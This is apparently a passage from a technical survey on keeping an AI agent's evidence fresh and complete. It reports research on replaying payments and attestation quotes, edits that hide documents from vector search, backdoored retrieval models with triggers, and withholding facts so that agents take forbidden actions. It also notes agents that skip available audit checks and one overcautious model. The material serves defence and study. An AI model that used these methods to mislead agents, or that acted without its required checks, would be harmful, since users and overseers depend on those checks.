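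On one live service, a single payment bought 248 deliveries. The blockchain would still settle the payment only once, because it records which authorisations it has used. But that record does not show whether the web server has already delivered the goods, so the server needs its own list of used authorisations.

Li and colleagues also point out that a list can miss copies that differ only in form. If the server stores a hash of the raw payment text, an adversary can change the hash without changing the payment by adding a space or reordering the fields. The server should store the payment's identity instead.

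*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tests which checks stop which attacks in a simulation of AP2, a purchasing protocol in which an agent carries a signed "mandate" from its user. The AP2 specification requires a signature and an expiry date, but does not require the verifier to remember used mandates or to confirm at the time of payment that the mandate is for the merchant being paid. The researchers added a context check, a single-use check, or both.

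| Checks on the mandate | Stops a repeat of the same purchase | Stops use for another task or merchant |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry | No | No |
| Signature, expiry and context | No | Yes |
| Signature, expiry and single use | Yes | No |
| All four | Yes | Yes |

The single-use check fails against a redirected mandate because the mandate has not been used before. These results follow from the logic of the checks, so the simulation mainly confirms that the software works. Lan and colleagues call the single-use value a nonce, but it is part of the mandate rather than a challenge sent by the verifier. The verifier can therefore record the value to detect reuse, but the value cannot prove that the mandate was signed recently.

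The verifier has to look up the value and record it in one indivisible operation. If these are separate steps, two copies that arrive together can both pass. Together, the checks took about 3.7 milliseconds per request, with 2.5 for the signature, 1.0 for the list and 0.2 for the context.

Lan and colleagues estimate that at 10,000 requests per second, a list covering 60 seconds needs several megabytes of memory. This looks too low, because their list peaked at about 12 megabytes in a test that ran for only ten seconds. That is roughly 120 bytes for each of 100,000 requests, so a full minute would need about 72 megabytes. This is still a small amount of memory, and an agent that checks a few hundred scan reports a day would need almost none.

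Li and colleagues prove in their Theorem 8 that replay fails if the server records each payment before delivering and keeps the record for longer than the freshness window W. But the record can still expire too soon, because their server accepts payments dated up to W in the past or the future. If W is 60 seconds, a payment dated 60 seconds ahead stays acceptable for two minutes. A record kept for 90 seconds satisfies the theorem's condition but expires 30 seconds before the payment does, and during that time the payment can be replayed. It is safer to keep each record until the recorded item's timestamp has left the window.

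### A nonce that nobody compared

A well-designed freshness check does nothing if the software skips the comparison. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (Sokolov, 2026) describes this fault in an open-source verifier for remote attestation.

Veraison starts each session by sending a nonce to the machine under examination. The machine's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records what software the machine has loaded, signs a "quote" that covers this record and the nonce. The machine returns the quote, and Veraison passes it to a "scheme", the module that judges that type of evidence.

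Sokolov tested a scheme that checked the signature and compared the measurements with approved values, but never compared the nonce in the quote with the session's nonce. An old quote sent to a new session therefore still received the verdict "affirming". In the scan example, an intruder could save a good quote from the scanner's server on Monday, replace the scanner on Tuesday, and resend the quote on Thursday.

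The fault was easy to miss because Veraison's result included the session's nonce. The surrounding framework had copied the nonce from its own records, so it was correct whatever the quote contained. A developer who saw it in the result could reasonably have assumed that something had checked it.

Sokolov's repair adds one line of code that makes the quote's nonce visible to Veraison's policy engine, and a short policy that compares it with the session's nonce. After the repair, Veraison rated one quote "affirming" in its own session and "contraindicated" in a new one, although the two submissions were byte-for-byte identical. The comparison also has to allow for the two text encodings Veraison uses for nonces, or it would reject good quotes too.

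The tests used a software-emulated TPM, but the fault lay in the verifier and would have affected quotes from a real chip in the same way. Sokolov also read the code of four other Veraison schemes. One, also for TPMs, had the same gap, while the three for other kinds of hardware compared the nonce correctly.

Sokolov reported the problem on 28 June 2026. A Veraison contributor proposed a change that exposes the nonce and adds replay tests, and a maintainer approved it. The change does not include the policy that compares nonces, so operators who want to reject old quotes have to supply one.

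RFC 9334, the attestation standard, lists three ways to establish freshness: nonces, synchronised clocks and epoch IDs (values that a trusted source sends out at intervals). Veraison used nonces and delivered them properly, but it left each scheme to compare the nonce in the evidence with the one issued, and two schemes omitted this check.

### "Recent" and "used once" need separate proofs

Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-TLS*, designed an attestation protocol and checked it with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a formal model of a protocol. They divided resistance to replay into two statements and proved each separately:

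- If the verifier accepts evidence containing a nonce, the verifier issued that nonce at some earlier point.
- The verifier does not accept evidence containing the same nonce more than once.

Neither statement implies the other. A verifier that never marks its nonces as used satisfies the first, but it will accept the same answer repeatedly. The second holds for a verifier that accepts any unfamiliar nonce once, but an adversary could give that verifier evidence that someone prepared months ago with a nonce they chose.

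The Veraison fault illustrates the difference. Suppose the verifier accepts a quote in its proper session and then accepts it again in a later one. The verifier issued the nonce in the quote, so the first statement still holds, but the second fails.

The first statement also concerns the order of events, not the time between them. It would still hold if the verifier issued a nonce on Monday and accepted the answer on Thursday. If the interval matters, an agent needs to discard unanswered nonces after a time limit.

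A third property is that the evidence comes from the machine being checked. A compromised machine could forward the verifier's nonce to a clean one with the same software and return the clean machine's answer, which would be recent, unused and validly signed. In PRA-TLS, a component next to the TPM encrypts the nonce with a key that only programs on the same machine can derive, and a protected program on the machine being checked verifies the result. Sasaki and colleagues proved, in their model, that a forwarded answer fails this check.

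In its current form, the protocol took a median of 1.3 seconds to open a connection, compared with about 3 milliseconds for an ordinary encrypted connection. The proofs cover only a model of the protocol, so they would not reveal an implementation that left out a comparison, as Veraison's did.

### Stale evidence without an attacker

Ordinary software often replays evidence. A search engine returns a copy of a page that it saved earlier. A cache answers a second request with the result of the first. When a connection fails, a program resends its last message without knowing whether the original arrived. Li and colleagues note that such retries can reuse a payment just as an adversary would. Lan and colleagues give another example, the replay of recorded requests during debugging.

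Caches can also return a stored response to the wrong request. In Li and colleagues' tests, nginx, a widely used web proxy, served a stored copy of a paid response to clients who had not paid. The application had not marked the response as uncacheable. A cache in front of a scanner could similarly return the report on an old version of a package when asked about a new one, if it stored reports by package name without the version.

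Stale evidence can pass a timestamp check if the timestamp records the wrong event. A search tool that signs its results on Thursday will put Thursday's date on a copy of a page saved on Monday. A scanner may examine a package on Thursday using a list of known flaws that it downloaded a month earlier. The agent cannot tell from the date of the tool call when the page was saved or when the list was last updated, so the signed text should include those dates.

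### Changes between check and action

Evidence can also go out of date after the agent has checked it. Suppose the agent confirms at 9:00 that a file is the one the scanner approved, and installs it at 10:00. If somebody replaces the file at 9:30, the installation is unsafe even though the check was correct. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Agents are exposed to it because they may take many steps between reading a result and acting on it, and the result stays in the prompt throughout.

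Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built a test of 66 realistic tasks to measure how vulnerable agents are to data changing between a check and the action that relies on it. They tried rewriting the user's prompt, monitoring the checked data for changes, and fusing tools to narrow the gap between check and action. Together these measures reduced the share of vulnerable runs from 12% to 8%. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reviews later work that found the same flaw to be common in ten open-source browser agents, since a web page can change after the agent has planned its next click.

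Payments have the same gap. An x402 server may deliver a resource as soon as the facilitator has seen the payment, before the blockchain has made it final. Li and colleagues found that even with an honest facilitator, up to 5.18% of such payments later failed, when the server could no longer take back its response.

The installer can rule out changes to a file since its scan by computing the hash of the exact bytes it is about to install, comparing it with the hash in the scan report, and then installing those bytes without reopening the file. A hash can't show whether researchers have disclosed a new flaw since the last check, so the agent has to check for new disclosures just before it installs.

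*CONTINUITY* runs such checks immediately before an action. Its verifier issues a single-use permit for one exact action, and the component that carries out the action first rechecks the permit's expiry, revocation, policy and nonce. If an agent retries an action under a new nonce, the component recognises the task and returns the earlier outcome without repeating the action. The full system stopped all 128 tested combinations of fault and type of work. Eight became possible again without replay protection, and four without the last-minute revocation check. The tests used scripted faults and a simulated world in which each action either happened completely or not at all. A real payment service can lose its connection partway through an action, and the component may then be unable to determine whether to try again.

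### Freeze and rollback attacks

An adversary who controls an agent's source of updates can keep the agent on old data for a long time. The Update Framework, a widely used design for distributing software securely, distinguishes two attacks of this kind. In a rollback attack, the adversary offers the client an older version than the one it already has. In a freeze attack, the adversary keeps offering the version the client already has, so the client never detects a newer one.

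Suppose Monday's clean report is number 41 and Wednesday's critical report is number 42. An agent that has seen 42 can use a counter to detect the rollback when the adversary offers 41. But the counter doesn't help if the agent has seen only 41 and the adversary keeps supplying it, because the number never goes backwards.

The Update Framework counters freeze attacks with a short-lived signed statement identifying the latest version. In the scan example, the scanner would sign "the latest report is number 41" every day, with each statement valid for one day. On Wednesday it would sign the same statement for number 42. An adversary could block the new statement and keep resending the old one, but only until the old one expired. The agent would then know that its information was out of date, but not what it had missed. A shorter lifetime exposes the freeze sooner, but the scanner must sign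 more often, and ordinary network failures will cause more false alarms.

Newer tools do not always include freshness checks. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) presents a library that checks a saved machine-learning model before loading it. The library stores a hash of the model file in an accompanying record and can protect the record with a message authentication code. In one test, Dhekne replaced the model file and its record with an older, previously valid pair, and the library accepted them. Dhekne lists this as an expected limitation and names counters, trusted timestamps and a trusted record of the current version as possible remedies. The record already contains its creation time, but the library does not use it to reject old pairs.

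### Choosing a window

A freshness window that is too long admits old reports, and one that is too short rejects good ones. The minimum length depends on how often reports are produced and how long they take to arrive. If the scanner examines each package once a day and a report can take ten minutes to arrive, a window shorter than 24 hours and 10 minutes can leave the agent without a valid report for part of the day.

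Freshness checks also need to allow for clock errors. Under Alqithami's condition, an agent whose clock is two seconds slow will reject a new report because its timestamp appears to be in the future. Lan and colleagues suggest a tolerance of about five seconds either way. Any such tolerance means the agent must remember used items for longer.

The upper limit on a report's age depends on how fast the world changes and how confident the agent must be. The earlier formula discounts an old clean report by s, the share of flaws that became known only after the scan. An agent that starts at even odds and wants to be 90% confident needs a likelihood ratio of at least 9, so s can be no higher than about 6%. If s grows by two percentage points a day, the agent can rely on the report for three days. An agent that wants to be 95% confident cannot accept any delay, because even a new report barely reaches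 that level.

In this example, any window of about one to three days would work. If flaws surfaced five times as fast, the report would be good enough for only about fifteen hours, and no window would work with a scanner that runs once a day. The agent would need more frequent scans, or a nonce and a new scan for each decision.

The three-day figure is meant for reports that are old by accident. An agent that has reason to expect deliberate replay should use the shortest window that the scanner can reliably meet. However, a shorter window makes it easier for an adversary who can delay messages to make good reports expire on the way. If no valid report arrives, whether the agent should wait or go ahead depends on the task. Postponing an installation for a day usually does little harm, but delaying an urgent security update may be more dangerous than installing it without a valid report.

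## Withheld evidence and checks for completeness

Suppose the agent accepts reports up to a week old, and an adversary stops Wednesday's report of a critical flaw from reaching it. On Thursday the agent still has Monday's clean report. The scanner signed that report, it concerns the right package, it is recent enough, and it correctly records what the scanner found on Monday. It passes every check described so far, because those checks examine only the reports the agent has received and cannot detect that Wednesday's is missing.

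Some conclusions hold even when an attacker withholds evidence. A genuine report of a critical flaw is a reason not to install the package, whatever else is missing, but the conclusion that no scan has found a flaw depends on every scan. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) makes the same distinction for claims about how agents behave. One verified breach contradicts the claim that an agent always followed a policy, even if other records are missing, while supporting the claim requires evidence that the records cover every action. Agents often need conclusions that depend on complete evidence, since permission to act usually depends on there being no objection.

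### Documents that a search no longer finds

Many retrieval systems use a language model to turn each document and each question into a vector, a long list of numbers. They return the documents whose vectors are closest to the question's. Someone who can edit a document can therefore try to move its vector away from those of the questions it answers.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Someone Hid It!*, tested an attacker who could only make a short addition to a document, as a contributor to a public wiki might, and who did not know the question, the retrieval model or the other documents. When they applied the attack to every relevant document for questions in economics, psychology, biology and robotics, recall fell clearly on six of seven retrieval models and barely changed on the seventh. On the worst-affected model, Qwen1.5-7B, the average share of relevant documents that appeared in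 the top 50 results fell from 44.2% to 37.5%.

That drop is about 15% of the documents the search would otherwise have found, so an attacker who needs to hide one particular document would usually fail. The attack is still worrying because it requires little access. Many systems use a reranker, a second model that reorders the first model's results, but it cannot restore a document that the first model left out. In tests of two pairs of first model and reranker, ranking quality still fell in 23 of 24 comparisons, mostly by a small amount.

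Li, Cao and colleagues know of no defence that works against this attack. Existing defences examine the documents that a search returns, and the edit keeps the document out of those results. A hash would expose the edit, but only if software checked the document even when the search did not return it. Li, Cao and colleagues also suggest that honest edits could have similar effects.

### A search model that suppresses evidence

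An adversary can also supply a compromised retrieval model without altering any documents. Organisations often download these models from public repositories because training one is expensive. *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) studies models that behave normally until a question contains a trigger, and then rank irrelevant passages above useful ones.

The experiments covered two retrieval models and three triggers, using 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and TriviaQA. On ordinary questions, the agent's F1 score changed by at most 1.92 points, so routine testing would probably not reveal the problem. On questions with a trigger, the score fell by 18.8 to 30.9 points.

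One trigger was the word "author", which users type in ordinary questions. On 90 unmodified questions containing that word, F1 was 13.9 to 34.7 points lower than with the original retrieval models. Further training on clean data did not remove the behaviour.

In another version, the model promoted a single existing document about Pavia Cathedral. For at least 99.8% of triggered questions, this document appeared among the top three results in every search round. The agents ran nearly one extra round on average and still gave worse answers, so repeating a search through the same model is a poor defence. Checking the collection would not help either, because every document in it is authentic and unchanged.

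### Text lost between the file and the model

A language model given a Word file usually receives text that another program has extracted from it. Some of these programs read only the main body. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) tested this with a manual that gave a maximum safe pressure of 80 psi in its footer, which was visible to anyone who opened the file in Word.

Li gave the manual to eight products in October 2026, ten times each, and the missing footer misled them in 58% of trials. Gemini, Codex, GitHub Copilot CLI and Google's Antigravity failed every time, the Claude chat assistant failed six times, and ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Claude Code never failed. Seven of the eight products were this consistent because the result depended mainly on how each product read the file. When Li gave three current models the extracted text directly and asked for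 the maximum pressure, all of them answered that the text did not state one. That was true of the text they had received, but a user would think it was true of the manual.

Ordinary files can lose text in the same way. In a sample of 1,000 real Word documents, 56% had text in a footer, 24% in a header and 13% in footnotes. Most footers probably contain only page numbers or a company name, but some contain limits and exceptions.

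Li also built a defence, Prism, which follows the published rules of the file format to work out what a person would see. It restored the footer, and it takes about half a millisecond per document on average. Slides take longer, about 12 seconds, because the format does not fix the order in which people read text boxes. In a separate mode, Prism compares another program's output with its own, and in that mode it wrongly flagged 5 of 193 harmless files. Prism can check for missing text because the file defines what the complete document contains.

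### Acting on incomplete results

Withheld evidence matters most when an agent is about to do something it cannot undo. *EpiSEM-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 300 tasks, each with one version in which the requested action is allowed and one in which it is forbidden. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay $42,800. The approver's limit is $50,000 in the allowed version and $30,000 in the forbidden one.

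The experimenters then removed facts such as the limit from the tool results. Everything that remained was true, and repeating a query did not recover the missing facts. In some runs the agent also had an audit tool that would return all the missing facts if called. For five of the ten models, the table shows the share of tasks in which an agent carried out the forbidden action at least once.

| Model | All facts shown | Facts withheld | Facts withheld, audit tool available |
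|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 3.0% | 21.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.3% | 33.3% | 15.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 4.0% | 45.7% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 12.0% | 53.7% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.3% | 97.3% | 94.0% |

The middle column counts a task if any of the omissions tested led to the forbidden action. This is a suitable measure of the risk from an adversary who can choose what to hide, but it overstates the risk from losing facts at random. For GPT-6-Luna, omissions led to the forbidden action only 7.9% of the time on average. The first column comes from a single run per task, so part of the increase in the middle column reflects its larger number of attempts.

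The audit tool reduced forbidden actions for all ten models, but it only helps if the agent uses it. With the tool available, Qwen3-14B completed 94.7% of the allowed tasks but fetched the missing facts first in only 15.4%, so it usually acted without knowing whether the action was allowed. GPT-6-Luna rarely did anything forbidden, but it was so cautious that it completed only 51% of the allowed tasks even when it could see every fact.

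DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used the tool best. In 58.4% of cases, it fetched the facts and then acted correctly in both versions of the task. The two models from OpenAI and Anthropic were fast variants, so those companies' larger models may do better.

### Why models overlook what is missing

An agent might guard against withheld evidence by asking a model whether anything is missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this on clinical notes in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. Some doctors use AI "scribes" to draft a note from a recorded consultation, and a second model, the judge, then compares the note with the transcript.

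One study tested eight judge designs on 500 pairs of notes that differed by one error. In 298 pairs the researchers had removed a fact from one note, and in the other 202 they had added or altered something. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the correct one, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 50%. The designs scored 79–94% on added or altered content but only 50–63% on omissions. When given a single note, as in real use, none of them flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than complete ones.

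This is probably because the judge can compare a false statement with the transcript, but an omission leaves it nothing to look up. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found a similar weakness in earlier models, which did worse when less text was missing and better when a placeholder marked each gap. A judge cannot add the placeholders itself, because it would first have to know where the gaps were.

Fox and colleagues got better results by changing the question:

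1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript, without seeing the note.
2. A further step removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity.
3. A model checks whether each fact on the list appears in the note.

This method flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. A single long prompt with the same procedure flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively. Both methods miss most omissions, especially when the removed fact still appears under another heading in the note.

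The comparison is a little unfair to the ordinary judges, which had to answer without reasoning first. One judge from another model family flagged about 20% of omissions with a false-alarm rate below 4%. Still, the basic asymmetry appeared in both families. It may not apply to people, since doctors in a separate study cited by Fox and colleagues caught omissions about as often as other errors, between a quarter and a third of each.

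The method works only because the transcript is a full record of the consultation. An agent looking at five search results has no such record to make a list from. Most of the defences below supply one as a signed statement, which software can use to work out what should be there.

### Numbered reports and hash chains

The simplest such statement is a number. Suppose the scanner numbers its reports on each package and signs the number with the rest of the report. As before, Monday's report is number 41 and Wednesday's is number 42.

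1. The agent's software checks the signatures on the reports it has received.
2. It puts them in order and looks for missing numbers. If it has 40 and 42, it knows that 41 exists and can ask for it. If nobody supplies it, the agent can treat the silence as bad news.
3. If it has 40 and 41, there is no gap to see, even though 42 exists. The scanner therefore also has to sign a current count, like the daily statement of its latest report number that exposes a freeze attack, and the software compares the count with the highest number it holds.

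An adversary can replay an old count as easily as an old report. If the agent accepts counts up to Δ old, the adversary can hide any report issued after the count it replays, so the completeness check may miss up to the last Δ of history. An agent that cannot tolerate this gap has to send a nonce and ask for a newly signed count.

The designer also has to decide what to number. If all packages share one counter, an agent interested in a single package will see gaps wherever other packages were scanned. Giving each package name its own counter avoids this, but a publisher could then escape a bad history by uploading the same file under a new name, where the count starts again at one. If the count covers exactly the scans the agent is asking about, the agent can also use it to see how many scans an adversary had to choose from, which was a guess in the earlier calculation for selective forwarding.

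A hash chain also stops the scanner from replacing report 41 undetected after issuing report 42. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that decides which tool calls an agent may make, uses both numbers and hashes, so its checker can tell a missing entry from an altered one. It also allows for lawful deletion of old data by erasing an entry's contents but keeping its hash and the decision it recorded, so the chain can still be checked.

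A hash chain remains valid if someone cuts entries off its end, which security researchers call a truncation attack. The checker in *BioFirewall* (2026), a design for screening what AI agents do in genetic engineering, can therefore take the latest hash and the number of entries from a separate source. Someone who controls the whole log can also replace it with a new chain, so *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, signs the latest hash at intervals or stores it with a separate service. The longer the interval, the more recent history could disappear unnoticed.

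Records also disappear without an attacker. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), a shared ledger silently lost 9.66% of its records when two programs wrote to it at once, and 31.32% when eight did. If a record disappears before it receives a number, the numbering shows no gap. The scanner should therefore assign a number when each scan starts, which would also reveal scans that somebody stopped halfway.

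### Events that nobody recorded

Numbers and hashes protect only what somebody wrote down. Completeness is an explicit non-goal of *Agent Flight Recorder*, the hash-chained log described earlier.

One remedy is to block an action until its record is stored. In *No Decision Without a Record* (2026), the program that approves an agent's actions returns an approval only after it has stored a lasting record of the decision. A scanner could likewise release a verdict only after a log had stored it. A logging failure would then stop the work instead of leaving an unnoticed gap in the log, but it would also delay legitimate work.

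Another check is to compare records kept by different parties. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a firm that claims a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. An auditor cannot tell from the agent's log alone whether it includes every email, but can compare it with the delivery log of the mail gateway that all outgoing email must pass through. If the gateway delivered an email that isn't in the agent's log, the agent's log is incomplete. An entry with no matching delivery means the email never went out. An email that bypassed the gateway could still be missing from both logs.

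The same approach could catch a scanner that withholds its own results. If a package registry's records show that the scanner downloaded the package on Wednesday, but the scanner has no report for that day, someone should investigate.

### Proving that a record does not exist

Sometimes the agent needs to confirm that a record does not exist. For example, before relying on Monday's report, it might ask a server whether the scanner has withdrawn it. An adversary who controls the server can hide the withdrawal notice and answer that there is none. The scanner could sign each answer on request, but its signing key would then have to stay online.

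The Domain Name System, which translates names such as example.com into network addresses, has a way around this in its security extensions, known as DNSSEC. The owner of a domain signs statements about the gaps between names in advance:

1. The owner sorts all the names in the domain.
2. For each pair of neighbours, the owner signs a statement that no name lies between them.
3. If somebody asks for "lion" in a domain that contains only "horse" and "tiger", the server returns the signed statement covering the gap from "horse" to "tiger".
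4. The person's software checks the signature and the expiry date, and confirms that "lion" would fall in that gap.

A DNSSEC server can prove that a name does not exist without holding the signing key, because the domain's owner has already signed statements identifying the gaps between existing names. The server cannot deny a name that exists, because the owner never signed a gap containing it. However, if the name was added recently, the server can still use an older statement until it expires. The statements also let outsiders list every name in the domain, so a later version of DNSSEC uses hashes of the names to make this harder.

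A Merkle tree can do the same job with one signature. Suppose the scanner sorts all its withdrawal notices by report number, builds a tree from them and signs the root. To show that the scanner has not withdrawn report 41, the server supplies the notices for reports 38 and 45, with the hashes that connect each to the root. The arrangement of the hashes reveals each notice's position in the tree. If the two notices are next to each other, the tree contains no notice for report 41. In a tree of a million notices, the proof needs at most about 40 hashes, or 1.3 kilobytes.

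The server can also prove that it has returned every scan report on a package. It supplies the reports as consecutive entries in a tree sorted by package, along with the entries immediately before and after them. If those two entries concern other packages, the set is complete.

All of this assumes that the signer sorted the list correctly. A dishonest scanner could file a report out of order, where a search would miss it. Someone who read the whole tree would find the report, but an agent that checks only a few entries would not.

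### Public logs and compared views

A dishonest scanner could also keep two different histories, giving one agent a signed count of 41 and everyone else a signed count of 42. Both signatures would be valid, and each history would look complete on its own.

Certificate Transparency addresses this problem for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Public logs keep the certificates in Merkle trees, and each log regularly signs its tree's current root and size. A log can prove that its tree contains a particular entry, and that a larger tree begins with all the entries of a smaller one, unchanged and in the same order. It could not prove the latter if it had dropped an old entry.

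If agents and auditors exchange the signed roots they have received, they can discover that a log has shown them different histories. Two signed roots that the log cannot show to belong to the same history are evidence of misconduct. The parties need to exchange only the roots, regardless of the log's length. However, an adversary who controls an agent's whole connection can prevent the comparison by blocking everyone else's roots.

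*No Decision Without a Record* explains that the operator of a certificate log can give the owner of a new certificate a signed promise to add it within a maximum delay, and that auditors discover a broken promise only afterwards. If scanners used such a log, an agent deciding on Thursday morning could miss a report issued on Wednesday night because it had not been added yet, even though nobody had cheated.

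Certificate Transparency logs list their entries in order of arrival, so they cannot give a short proof that an entry is absent. Organisations called monitors read every entry instead. An agent checking such a log for a bad report would have to do the same or trust a monitor.

### Proofs that a search ran correctly

Numbers and sorted lists can show whether reports with fixed names are missing. They do not help when an agent searches a large collection by meaning, because nobody can list in advance which passages a query should return. The search provider can still prove that it ran an agreed search method on an agreed index.

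1. The provider builds the index and publishes a commitment to it, a short value that it cannot later match to a different index.
2. The client sends its question as a vector.
3. The provider returns the results with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the search was correct without revealing the rest of the index.
4. The client checks the proof against the published commitment.

*V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produces a proof only when a client challenges a result. It commits to each version of the collection separately, so a client can tell which version a result came from. *Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, 2026) produces proofs for searches that use HNSW. Most large systems use this method, which moves through a network of linked documents towards the ones closest to the question. In the paper's tests, a proof for a search of a million vectors took 0.8 seconds to produce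 and 40 milliseconds to check. With 100 million vectors, a proof took 2.0 seconds to produce, which is fast enough for many agents.

Such a proof would expose a provider that stopped a search early to save money, pushed down results it disliked, or answered from an old index. The client can detect an old index only if it also knows which commitment is current.

The proof would not catch either of the retrieval attacks described earlier. A document edited to avoid certain questions is far from them in the committed index, so leaving it out is the correct result. The hidden trigger in the retrieval model takes effect when the model turns the question into a vector, before the part of the search that the proof covers.

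Avramov and colleagues state that their guarantee is relative to the index and does not show that the index is well formed. A provider could leave Wednesday's report out of the index, or include it without any links leading to it, and the search would never reach it. HNSW search is also approximate, so even an honest provider's search sometimes misses the closest document.

### Independent channels and required searches

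Without a signed list to check against, an agent's most useful defence against omission is to request the same evidence through several channels. To hide a signed report, an adversary must block every channel, because a single copy is enough, whereas getting a forged report past a group of validators requires compromising enough of them. If each of three channels independently has a 10% chance of dropping a report, the chance that all three drop it is 0.1%. The agent should therefore pool the reports it receives and use the latest, rather than take a vote.

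The channels have to fail independently. Two search services may not do so even if they use different retrieval models, since Li, Cao and colleagues found that the same edited document became harder to find on most of the models they tried. A keyword search might be a better second channel because it does not compare vectors. Two services that share an index will both miss any document absent from it.

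Evidence can also be missing because the agent never searched for it. Alqithami notes that messages from other agents can influence an agent's searches, and so determine which genuine evidence it sees. For example, an agent that searches only for clean reports will mostly find clean reports. Alqithami proposes a condition called QueryOK, which a belief revision contract could require before new evidence is accepted. It holds only if the agent has followed a search policy fixed in advance, including required searches for contrary evidence.

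In the scan example, the policy might require the agent to request the scanner's latest report, any withdrawal notices and any newly disclosed flaws. The software would record each required query and its response, or note that none came. The router would use Monday's clean report to update its belief only if that record was complete.

Alqithami has neither built nor tested this policy. The case for making the searches compulsory is fairly strong, because agents in both *EpiSEM-Bench* and the earlier tests of optional review often skipped available checks. But the record would prove only that the agent ran the searches. A compromised retrieval model could return irrelevant passages for every required query, and an adversary who knew the policy would know which results to block. Signed proofs of absence would help against blocking, because the software could then reject an empty result that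 came without one.

Requiring an agent to search for contrary evidence can also lead it to reject a safe package. Twenty scans of a safe package will probably produce at least one false alarm, just as twenty scans of an unsafe one will probably produce at least one clean report. The agent has to count the scans that found nothing as well as any that raised an alarm.

When the software finds a gap, it should tell the model exactly what is missing, for example by putting "report 42 exists but did not arrive" in the tool result. The results with placeholders in *AbsenceBench* suggest this would help, but agents have often ignored warnings attached to evidence. The software should block an action as risky as an installation until the report arrives.

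### Complete relative to what

Every check in this section compares what the agent has with a set that somebody defined, and none can detect evidence outside that set.

| Check | Set it covers | What can still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered reports with a current count | Reports this scanner issued on this package | Another scanner's report, or one on the same file under a different name |
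| Signed gaps between names | Names the owner put on the list | A name the owner left off |
| Public log | Entries submitted to the log | A report that nobody submitted |
| Proof of a vector search | The index the provider committed to | A document that never entered the index |
| Reconstruction of a file | Text that the file would display | A page somebody deleted before sending the file |
| List of facts from a transcript | Facts on the recording | A symptom the patient never mentioned |

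Who defines the set therefore matters as much as the cryptography. If the package's publisher commits to the list of scan reports, the publisher can leave out the bad ones and then prove that the list is complete. A scanner has less reason to omit reports, and a registry that requires every scanner to submit its reports has even less. Whoever defines the set, it cannot include flaws that nobody has found yet.
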